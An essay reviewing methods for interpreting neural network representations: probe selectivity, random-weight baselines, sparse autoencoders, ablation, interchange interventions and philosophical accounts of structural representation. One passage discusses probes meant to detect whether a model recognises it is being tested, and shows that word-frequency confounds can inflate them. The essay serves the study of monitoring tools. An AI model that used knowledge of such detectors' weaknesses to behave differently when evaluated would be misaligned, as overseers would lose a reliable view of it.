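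The first step of this argument is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Suppose the activations record each letter of a word separately, with one direction for "r in first place", another for "r in second place", and so on. A linear probe can add these up to get the number of r's, even if the network never counts them. Testing the probe on words it wasn't trained on rules out memorising, but the probe could still be doing the counting itself.

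### Why selectivity scores are hard to compare

The size of a selectivity score also depends on how easy the labels are to guess. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied networks on tasks that require keeping track of something, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or how a string of brackets nests. Its control swaps whole series of labels between sequences, and control probes did no better than a guess based on position. That guess is right 50 per cent of the time for the odd-or-even task and about 24 per cent for the brackets. The real probes were almost perfect on both tasks, so their selectivity was about 0.50 for odd-or-even and 0.76 for brackets. This difference is not evidence about how well the networks keep track of ones and brackets.

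When a property has few possible answers, a probe trained on control labels can score higher than one trained on the real labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the probe's ten best guesses. For an object's colour, which had about eight possible answers, one probe scored 0.824 on the real labels and 0.882 on the control labels. For a country's capital, a probe on the same model scored only 0.40, but this is better evidence because the control probe scored 0.13. The paper rejects the colour result, along with five similar ones, as a false positive. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that information about colour is missing, because a test this easy could not have shown whether it was there.

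Selectivity can also exceed the real probe's score. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two models for twelve properties, some of them numerical, such as how common a word or word sequence is. They scored the numerical properties with R² on unseen data, which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. If a real probe scored 0.6 and its control probe −0.2, selectivity would be 0.8. Accuracy, the score for categorical properties, can't be negative, so selectivity isn't on the same scale for the two kinds of property.

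### Does high selectivity show that a network encodes a property?

Researchers often read selectivity this way. For example, the large survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the property. It also warns that a probe cannot show that the network uses the property, and recommends further experiments to test that. But even its claim about encoding goes beyond what selectivity shows.

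*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that a classifier can do far better on real labels than on shuffled ones without using a neural network's states. Several groups have tried to read from a model's activations whether it recognises that someone is testing it. They score their methods on a set of 400 prompts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Noël trained a classifier that used only how often certain words occurred in each prompt. It scored 0.993 on the real labels, where guessing would score 0.5, and 0.515 on shuffled labels. The gap of 0.478 is close to the largest possible. The test prompts were mostly multiple-choice questions, so words such as "choice" distinguished them from the others.

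A different control on the same prompts gave a very different result. The published method takes the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and uses it as a direction for separating the 400 prompts. Noël randomly swapped the members of each contrasting pair, which removes the direction's meaning. The meaningless directions still reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores, partly because the method reports the score from the best layer and ignores which way the direction points.

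Some studies add a control based on the text alone. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) looks for signs that a model saw a test's questions during training. It requires both a control with random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets of questions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three controls. Shuffled labels test whether activations and labels are connected at all, a random compression to 64 numbers tests how much of the information survives, and text features test what one could predict without the model.

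A text-only control would have exposed the problem in Noël's example, but it isn't conclusive either. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a perfect classifier working from the text would do at least as well as any probe on any network. The comparison is therefore informative only if the probe and the text classifier are both limited, and the result depends on those limits. If a simple probe on the activations beats an equally simple classifier on the text, the network has made the property easier to extract.

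Even when a probe for a property is highly selective, the network may not have a state for that property in particular. One example is the property of being either a noun or a word that ends in "-ed". If a probe can read both parts from a layer, a slightly more flexible probe can combine them. It will also work on new words, so its selectivity could be high. But a network that deals with nouns and word endings separately need not represent the combination. Control tasks help to exclude properties that the probe has to memorise item by item, but not the many regular properties that it can put together from others.

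Hewitt and Liang may have found a real case of this. Their probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. They suspect that the probe combined two separate signals, one for proper nouns and one for the plural "-s". The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead for using an even better probe, since more accurate probes make fewer mistakes overall. That would give a better estimate of the information in the activations, but it would not show whether the network or the probe had combined the signals.

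## What does a comparison with untrained networks show?

In a random-network baseline, the researcher takes a network with the same architecture as the original, gives it random weights, trains a new probe on its activations to predict the same labels, and compares the two probes' scores. A control task instead uses the original network and changes the labels.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on networks that analyse brain recordings, treats the network's architecture and the probe's capacity as separate explanations of a high score. Each therefore needs its own control. Hewitt and Liang also described selectivity as complementary to random baselines. Using both controls together gives four scores.

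| | Real labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | The result to be explained | What a probe can memorise from the trained states |
| Untrained network | What a probe can recover without any training of the network | What a probe can memorise from the untrained states |

Suppose a probe on the trained network scores well on the real labels. What this means depends on the other three scores:

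- If all three are low, training has made the property easier to read, and the probe isn't just memorising.
- If the untrained network also scores well on the real labels, but both networks score badly on the arbitrary ones, the probe has found a real regularity that was already readable before training.
- If the trained network scores well on both kinds of label and the untrained network on neither, training has made the items easier to tell apart, and the probe may be memorising a label for each.
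- If all four scores are high, the probe can learn almost anything from either network.

A probing result can pass a shuffled-label control but fail a comparison with an untrained network. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed language models throughout their training on tasks that involve comparing two numbers. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56, where guessing would score about 0.5, so the real result passed that control. But a probe on the network before its first training step already scored between 0.86 and 0.89. The test pairs were new to the probe, although it had already seen the individual numbers. A probe that has learned a low value for 17 and a high value for 42 can get that pair right even if the network never compares them. The study concludes that these scores do not show that the model encodes the comparison.

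### Why do untrained networks score so well?

Random weights scramble a layer's input, but they destroy surprisingly little of it. The main mathematical reason is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Take any n points, in a space of any number of dimensions, and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Then there is a linear map f into a space of k dimensions, with k roughly proportional to (log n)/ε², such that every pair of points u and v satisfies

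(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖².

The usual proof shows that a random map will probably work. If f multiplies each point by a suitably scaled matrix of normally distributed random numbers, the squared distance between two points stays the same on average, and it varies less around that average as k grows. When k is large enough, every pair will probably stay within the tolerance.

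A random matrix that takes 1,000 points from a space of a million dimensions into one of 2,126 has at least a 99 per cent chance of keeping all 499,500 squared distances within 20 per cent of their original values. The distances themselves then stay within 11 per cent. Most change much less, typically by about 2 per cent even with only 1,024 dimensions. A representational similarity analysis, which compares distances, would therefore give nearly the same result for a layer that applied such a matrix as for its input.

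Real layers also apply a non-linear function, which the lemma doesn't cover. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. This distorts distances and could in principle give two different inputs the same activation pattern. But if a unit's weights are random numbers centred on zero, with no constant added, two different inputs will almost certainly produce different activations unless the unit outputs zero for both. The chance that it outputs zero for both is at most one half. A layer of 100 such units therefore gives both inputs the same activations with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰. As with BERT, giving different inputs different activations is enough in principle for a probe to recover any of the inputs' properties.

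A random layer can even make a property easier to read. A single cut-off on the road can reproduce only 8 of the 16 ways of labelling the four towns "yes" or "no". If we feed the towns' kilometre marks into enough ReLU units with random weights and thresholds, a linear probe on those units can reproduce all 16, because the units' outputs change slope at different points along the road.

### Grammatical tags, syntax trees and Othello

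Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They used four training tasks, including predicting words and translating English into German. They then used probes with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech (45 tags) and its supertag (1,327 tags), a much more detailed description of how the word combines with its neighbours. They also varied how much data they trained the probes on.

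The table gives the percentage accuracy for the best layer of the best trained network and of the untrained ones. The "most common tag" method does not use the network and gives each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data.

| Labels | Probe's data | Commonest tag | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
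| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

The measured benefit of training the network depends heavily on how much data the probe gets. With all the data, training the network improved part-of-speech accuracy by only 3.2 points. With 1 per cent of the data, the improvement was 15.3 points, and the untrained network did worse than choosing the most common tag.

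Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data could recover the neighbouring words from an untrained network's state and memorise which tags went with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single state. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. Training seems to have made grammar easier to recover from the states, even though it made the words of the sentence harder to recover.

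In the trained networks, parts of speech were usually easier to decode from the lower of the two layers. The untrained networks showed the same pattern, with accuracy of about 94 per cent for the lower layer and 90 for the upper, so the architecture can produce it without any learning. The pattern therefore does not by itself show that networks learn to process simple grammar in lower layers and more complex features in higher ones.

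Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for something much closer to structural resemblance as philosophers define it. Linguists can draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree that links words to one another, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The probe looks for a single linear map B under which, for the activation patterns hᵢ and hⱼ of any two words in a sentence,

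‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between word i and word j.

The researchers then connected the words of each new sentence using the shortest predicted distances and counted how many links were correct. Their strongest baseline was an LSTM layer with random weights on top of ELMo's vectors for single words. They also tried joining each word to the next.

| | Correct links (%) | Rank correlation of distances |
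|---|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| Random layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The trained and untrained networks in the table differ in degree, although Hewitt and Manning report that suitable maps exist for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines". The random layer had 39 per cent of ELMo's advantage over the simple chain measured by correct links, and 60 per cent measured by correlation. When Hewitt and Manning inspected the random layer's trees, they found mostly simple departures from the chain. Much of the layer's score therefore reflects word order, which is already in the input and predicts many links because English words often depend on their neighbours.

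The clearest result in favour of training comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. They then used probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best error rates across the eight layers were as follows.

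| | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 25.4 | 1.7 |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time, so even the untrained network did much better than guessing. Li and colleagues expected this, since a random network preserves some information about the moves. A probe that identified every occupied square but chose the disc colours at random would be wrong roughly 23.5 per cent of the time, half of 47 per cent. The untrained network's error rates are slightly higher than that, so its probes apparently recovered where the players had moved but not which discs had since changed colour.

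Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely reduced its errors on the untrained network but almost eliminated them on the trained one. The same kind of probe was used on both networks, so its flexibility can't explain the difference. The linear probe showed a smaller improvement from training, but a small improvement with one set-up doesn't show that training added little. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported linear representations in the same trained network.

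### Interpretable features in random networks

A probe looks for a property the researcher has already chosen. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to find properties without choosing them first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. If a feature is active mainly on legal terms, for example, researchers may conclude that the original network has a state for legal terms. A language model usually describes each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

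In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and to copies with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for small models.

In another control, they kept the trained weights but gave each word fragment a new random input vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. The interpretable features therefore depended on structure in the input but did not require a trained network.

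A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an input x combines a few features, so that

x = Dz + e,

where the columns of D are the features' directions, z lists how strongly each feature is present (mostly zeros), and e is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + We.

The features have different directions, but the list z is unchanged, so an autoencoder can still be trained to find it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser than the input, and they leave open which effect matters more.

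In the trained model's later layers, features tended to be active on a wider variety of word fragments than features of the random models, which remained active on only one or a few. This is some evidence that training had produced more abstract features, although the interpretability score did not reflect the difference.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clearer gap by looking for features in individual dimensions of three language models. Average scores were between 0.60 and 0.68 for versions with random weights and between 0.76 and 0.84 for trained ones. The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input vectors that pass through random projections. It counted a feature as discoverable if it scored at least 0.75. None of the 175 features reached that score in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. This threshold makes the contrast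 between random and trained models look sharper than the averages do. The paper also tested only one set of random weights per model.

The method of analysis can also produce a high score by itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language models fully trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when single features had to pick out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used features to make targeted changes to the model.

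These results cast doubt on the scores, but the "random" directions were not fully random in every version. In one, training could move each feature's direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

### The dead salmon

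In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and proposes a test. The researcher applies the whole analysis to B networks with random weights and calculates

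p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Correcting for multiple tests would have removed the false positives in the dead salmon scan, but it often isn't enough for networks, because a random network can do far better than chance for reasons other than luck.

The paper made this comparison for three familiar probing results. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The paper adds that the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the input vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

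In the third result, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations as it processed their names. The model's input vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the same vectors gave 0.38 after passing through layers with random weights. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, which rules out chance but doesn't measure how large the improvement was.

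Training makes a clear difference in some other fields. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) compared eight trained models with six random ones on 78 tasks of recognising parts of molecules, and most of the trained models did substantially better.

### What should stay fixed?

The geography baseline was only partly untrained, because it randomised the later layers but kept the trained input vectors. The 0.45 and most of the 0.38 were therefore products of training. Hewitt and Manning also put their random layer on top of trained word vectors, while Zhang and Bowman randomised everything. Comparison with a baseline that keeps trained input vectors shows what the later layers add, while comparison with a fully random network shows what training adds to the whole system.

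Researchers can use other baselines to test different claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising one block of layers, using a partly trained network or rotating a layer's activations at random. A rotation leaves every distance between states unchanged, so it can test a claim about what individual units do, but not a claim that distances between states match distances in a domain.

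Some baselines are bound to score at chance. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) tested whether the states of models that answer questions about videos indicate whether the frames so far contain the answer. In one control, they applied a probe to the input vector for the last word fragment of the prompt. That fragment was the same whether or not the answer had appeared, so the control scored exactly 0.500. They say that such a control "cannot fail" and is not evidence on its own. The input vectors for the images could differ between the two conditions, and probes on them scored between 0.58 and 0.68 even after the researchers had balanced the timing of the frames. A model could fail to beat this second baseline, so beating it is more informative than beating the first.

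Those controls used input vectors rather than untrained networks, but the same point applies to untrained networks. If every weight in a network is random, including the input vectors, its states contain no information about where a new town is beyond what the town's name suggests, so a probe trained on them will almost certainly do badly on new towns. If a probe on the trained model does better, that confirms the model learned some geography from its training text, which hardly anyone doubted. Keeping the trained input vectors and randomizing only the other weights makes the test harder and more informative about the later layers.

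### A random projection of a map is still a map

An untrained network's states may really resemble the domain, so a high score from one is not necessarily a reason to distrust the analysis.

Suppose an untrained network receives the kilometre marks of the four towns and multiplies them by a random weight w. Its states lie at 0, w, 2w and 4w. Unless w is zero, the distances between them correlate perfectly with the distances on the road. The trained network with states at 0, 1, 3 and 4 scores only 0.80, so subtracting the untrained network's score of 1 gives −0.20. Both networks' states still resemble the road, despite the negative result. The untrained network preserves the relative distances in its input without having learned anything about the road.

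The baseline therefore tests what training added, not whether there is any resemblance. Someone who thinks resemblance is enough for representation can't use the baseline to rule out the untrained network. On that view, the untrained states represent the road, and do so more accurately than the trained ones.

If the untrained network's score set the minimum for representation, whether a network's states represented the road would depend on how helpful its input was. Suppose another trained network receives the towns' names instead of their kilometre marks and ends up with exactly the same states, at 0, 1, 3 and 4. An untrained network given names would probably score much lower than 0.80, so these states would pass, although the same states would fail with kilometre marks as input.

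Comparing trained networks with one another doesn't solve the problem either. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned highly similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal model of the board than earlier studies provided. The similarity makes it unlikely that the result was a quirk of one network. But all seven received the same kind of input, so their similarity could reflect structure already present in that input. The comparison with an untrained network is better evidence on this point, because that network received the moves too and probes of it still misclassified a quarter of the squares.

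### Can only what training added explain success?

The best defence of the baseline is that resemblance should help explain success. Li and colleagues' untrained Othello network gave an illegal move as its first choice 93 per cent of the time. After training on random legal games, it did so 0.01 per cent of the time. Nothing the two networks share can by itself explain why one succeeds and the other fails. If resemblance matters because it explains success, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think, then the resemblance in the untrained network explains nothing, because that network has no success to explain. The fall in the probe's error rate from about 25 per cent to 1.7 per cent is the result that deserves attention.

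This seems right about differences between networks, but inherited structure may still play a part in the trained network's success. If a driver has always had a good map and finally learns to read it, learning to read it explains why they no longer get lost, but the map also helps explain how they find their way.

Some artificial systems work like this by design. Zhang and Bowman describe reservoir computing, in which engineers keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only the classifier that reads its states. People have used such systems for speech recognition and predicting time series. Training does not change the random network's states, so its trained and untrained scores must be equal. Yet the classifier depends on those states and would fail if they lost the relevant information about the input.

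Ordinary training can also leave a useful property no easier to read than before. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks to classify pictures by colour, shape or texture. Before training, a linear probe could already read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, so training the network to recognise colour could not improve that score. A defender can reply that the improvement appears in later layers, where the untrained network had started to lose information and the trained one kept it. That is a good reply for AlexNet, but it is not available for reservoir computing.

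Training can even reduce a score. Hermann and Lampinen found that properties irrelevant to a network's task became harder to read than in the untrained network, though probes still did better than chance. Sometimes this happened to relevant properties too. When colour and shape predicted the correct answer equally well, AlexNet favoured colour, and shape became harder to read from some layers than before training. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which 80 per cent of the labels in an image data set were corrupted. A simple classifier that read the network's internal states was more accurate when the network had random weights than when it had trained ones. In such cases, a negative difference shows that training made a property less accessible, but the states may still carry a good deal of information about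 it.

A probe can do better on a trained network than on an untrained one even if the trained network doesn't use the probed property. For example, training that makes nouns easier to identify will probably also improve a probe for the combined property "noun or word ending in -ed", even if the network never uses the combination. To find out which properties the network uses, researchers have to intervene on its states, as Li and colleagues went on to do with the Othello board. However, a flexible enough intervention method can match even an untrained network to an algorithm.

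## Is it enough to require that the network uses the resemblance?

Most philosophers who base representation on resemblance agree that resemblance alone is too easy to find. They usually reply to the triviality objection that a resemblance counts only if the system exploits it. A system exploits a resemblance when its processing relies on the resemblance and this helps explain why the system succeeds at some task. On this view, matches under contrived relations don't count, because the system doesn't use them.

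### Place cells and the colour of neurons

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed this reply in detail. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws heavily on Shea's account and retells two of its examples.

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus of rats and other mammals. Each cell fires mostly when the animal is in one particular place. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly, so the connections among the cells match the layout of the places. According to several models of route planning, a rat's brain can also run this network "offline" and use the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, the processing depends on the connections, and the rat reaches its goal because the connections match the layout.

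The second example uses the slight differences in hue between neurons. Some pairing of a person's neurons with nearby objects may well make "redder than" among the neurons match a relation among the objects. But it's very unlikely that any process in the brain takes a difference in hue as input, so the hues don't represent the objects, however good the match is.

This is a fairly good answer to Newman, who held that a claim about structure is informative only if it concerns a definite relation. On Shea's view, the system's own processing, not the theorist, determines which relations matter. This excludes "saved in consecutive files" for the same reason it excludes hue. It also excludes straight-line distance in any network whose later layers don't respond to it, even if the distances match the road perfectly.

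### Does success depend on how close the match is?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require success to depend causally on the degree of resemblance. A researcher could test this by making the resemblance better or worse, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the system does better or worse at its task.

Suppose the network with states at 0, 1, 3 and 4 has to name the town nearest to any given town on our road, and does so by finding the nearest state. It answers correctly for A, B and D. For C it answers D, which is two kilometres away, although B is only one. If we move the state for C from 3 to 2, the states match the road perfectly and the mistake disappears. The resemblance explains the correct answers, and the one misplaced state explains the mistake.

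Success doesn't have to improve smoothly, though. Moving the state for C from 3 to 2.6 raises the correlation between the two sets of distances from 0.80 to 0.92 without changing any answer, because C is still slightly closer to D than to B. At 2.4 the correlation is 0.97 and the answer for C becomes correct. A researcher who tried only the smaller change might wrongly conclude that the resemblance was irrelevant.

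The requirement also helps distinguish misrepresenting from not representing. Improving the chess network's lucky match with the road would not improve its chess, so the network doesn't exploit that match. If the navigation network with the misplaced towns matched the road better, it would give drivers better directions. We can therefore say that it represents the road badly, without setting a minimum score.

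### Do thermostats pass the test?

Facchin objects that some simple detectors meet the conditions that philosophers set for structural representations. In some thermostats, for example, a metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer. The order and spacing of the strip's positions match those of the temperatures. The switch responds to the strip's position, and the thermostat works better the more closely the positions follow the temperature. But the strip seems to be just a link in a causal chain between the air and the heater. If it meets the conditions, then the conditions don't seem to pick out anything distinctively representational.

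Gładziejewski and Miłkowski maintain that structural representations differ from detectors. One way to defend the difference is to require that the processing respond to relations *among* the states. The thermostat needs only the strip's current position, whereas the rat's brain has to relate cells for several places, most of which the rat isn't in.

This reply works for the simplest detectors, but it doesn't draw a sharp line. A thermostat with a dial compares the strip's position with a set point, which is already a relation between two states. A defender may have to accept that such a thermostat represents temperature very minimally. That seems tolerable, and it concedes much less than admitting that every layer of every network represents the road.

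### Two conditions for language models

Williams divides exploitation into two conditions and asks whether language models meet them. *Causal sensitivity* requires later processing to respond to the relations among the internal states. *Success relevance* requires success at the task to depend on how well those relations match the target.

An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provides evidence on causal sensitivity. They asked language models for the capital of Poland, after giving the capital of France as an example. At certain layers, the network added a particular vector to its activations, which changed its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the network was processing other countries, and this changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

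The intervention often failed to change the answer, although it moved the right capital up the network's ranking of possible next words. In 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. It worked better on some other relations, such as the one between a verb and its past tense.

Even the successful cases do not establish causal sensitivity as Williams defines it. They show that later layers respond to an added vector, but the condition requires those layers to respond to a relation between states, such as the offset from the state for France to the state for Paris. Williams suggests that the network might compute that offset and apply it to Poland, but calls this speculative. Sensitivity to one kind of offset would also be little evidence of sensitivity to distance in general, so researchers have to test each relation separately.

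Success relevance excludes matches with things that have nothing to do with the task. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain processes the distances between its own states, the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies.

To apply this condition, we have to know a system's task, which is hard to identify for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people are likely to write.

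Following Shea, Williams uses a system's history to determine its task. A frog's task is to catch flies rather than small dark moving things, because catching flies is what preserved the habit of snapping. Likewise, a model trained only to predict the next word has the task of producing probable text. If developers train it further on human ratings of whether its answers are helpful and honest, it can acquire the task of giving true answers. This is a reasonable way to choose between tasks, but it oddly implies that two networks with identical weights could have different tasks, and so represent different things, if they got those weights in different ways.

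An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to the test that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski have in mind. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, then pushed the models' activations towards or away from the values that would give each city its true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

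Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, so Chen and colleagues should have scored them on how probable their answers were, not on whether the answers were true. The experiment also didn't compare the match with geography to rival matches, such as a match with the statistics of place names.

### Does deleting a direction show what the network needs?

A more common test of use is to delete what a probe reads. Researchers find the direction along which a probe reads a property, remove that direction from the activations while the network is running, and measure how much worse the network does at its task. If w is a vector of length one in the probe's direction, the activation pattern h becomes

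h′ = h − (h · w)w.

Researchers usually take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

*Refit the Probe* undermines both conclusions by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion and showing that the information was still there. For one network on the bracket task, the first probe and the new one both had an accuracy of 1.000. For another on the odd-or-even task, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. The paper repeated the check on 15 combinations of task and architecture with four training runs each, and in 58 of the 60 runs the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

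A two-unit layer shows how this can happen. Suppose both units record the same yes-or-no answer y, so the activation pattern is (y, y), and the probe reads the first unit. Deleting that unit's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second unit. If the rest of the network uses the first unit, its performance collapses even though y is still available. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change even though the network relies on y.

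To remove more of the information, the paper deleted one direction, trained a new probe, deleted that probe's direction too, and continued until no linear probe could beat chance or it reached a limit on the number of directions. On the odd-or-even task and a task that involved tracking a series of rearrangements of three objects, deleting a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole set reduced it by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten cases, while deleting random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 4 per cent. Networks that had seemed not to use the information in fact depended on it heavily.

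In one run, the opposite happened. After the researcher deleted 23 directions, a new linear probe did hardly better than guessing, but the network still solved its task. The network may not need the property, even though it was readable, or the layer may also store it in a non-linear form that the deletions were not designed to remove.

The paper also compared layers in larger, pretrained networks fine-tuned on the bracket task. In one, a probe read the nesting depth best from the last of twelve layers, with 98.8 per cent accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it reduced performance by about 30 percentage points on average. Deleting one direction measures only how fragile a layer is, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the network relies most on the layer with the best match.

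### Swapping part of a state

Deletion can at best show that a network needs some information. To test a more specific claim about how the network uses it, researchers swap information between inputs.

In one example task, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. For "circle, circle; square, square", the answer is yes because the objects match in both pairs. For "circle, square; star, moon", the answer is also yes because the objects differ in both pairs. One algorithm for this task checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results.

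In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces part of its internal state with the value that part takes on another input. Suppose the first input has two matching pairs, and the second has a left pair that doesn't match. If the researcher swaps in the second input's value for whether the left pair matches, the algorithm has one mismatch and one match, so its answer changes from yes to no. If the network runs this algorithm, its answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

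Researchers first have to decide which part of the state to swap. Single units rarely correspond to the variables of an algorithm, so they use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-describes the layer in new coordinates. They apply φ to the states for both inputs, swap the coordinates assigned to the variable, and use the inverse φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. The rest of the network then runs as usual. To choose φ, researchers usually search for the rotation of the layer's axes that gives the highest accuracy.

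### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every network then implements every algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
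- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation pattern that leads to it without a tie.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm. Its units can follow the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers.

None of these assumptions is very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove, for instance, that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights meets the second with probability one, if we ignore computer rounding.

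The proof is easiest to follow with the four towns. Suppose a network classifies each town, without error, as being in the western half of the road (A and B) or the eastern half (C and D). Now suppose we toss a coin once for each town and get heads for A and C, and tails for B and D. A deliberately contrived algorithm looks up the town's result and stores it as a variable. It then gives the correct half if the stored result matches that town's toss, and the wrong half otherwise. Without any swaps the stored result always matches, so the algorithm never makes a mistake.

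To show that the network "implements" this algorithm, we number the towns 1 to 4 and choose a φ that gives the state for A the coordinates (1, 1), the state for B (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate alone identifies the town. We assign the first to the coin toss and leave the second for everything else. If we run the network on A and swap in the first coordinate from B, we get (2, 1), which never occurs when the network runs normally. The algorithm now has tails stored for a town whose toss was heads, so it should answer "east". φ⁻¹ is not yet defined at (2, 1), so we can define its value there to be any unused activation pattern for which the network answers "east".

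There are 12 such mixed pairs. In four of them the two towns had the same coin toss result, so the answer stays the same, and in the other eight it flips. Once we find a suitable pattern for each pair, the network passes every possible test for using the coin tosses, although it has never had access to them.

The general proof does this layer by layer. Each coordinate can identify the whole input because there are only countably many states, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. There are always enough unused patterns because a network's output changes continuously. If one pattern clearly leads to the answer "east", so do all of the uncountably many patterns close to it.

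The theorem restores the freedom that requiring exploitation was supposed to remove, because the researcher can choose any re-description of the layer, just as Newman could choose any relation. Swapping information makes the test causal, but φ⁻¹ can work as a list of instructions for producing the right answers. The theorem doesn't undermine a claim about a relation specified in advance, however. If a philosopher says that a network exploits the straight-line distances between its states, a complicated φ can't make that true. The problem arises when researchers search without limits for the vehicles of representation.

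### Can anyone find these maps in practice?

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and tested them on new inputs. The simplest left the units as they were, the second rotated the layer, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can bend the state space in complicated ways.

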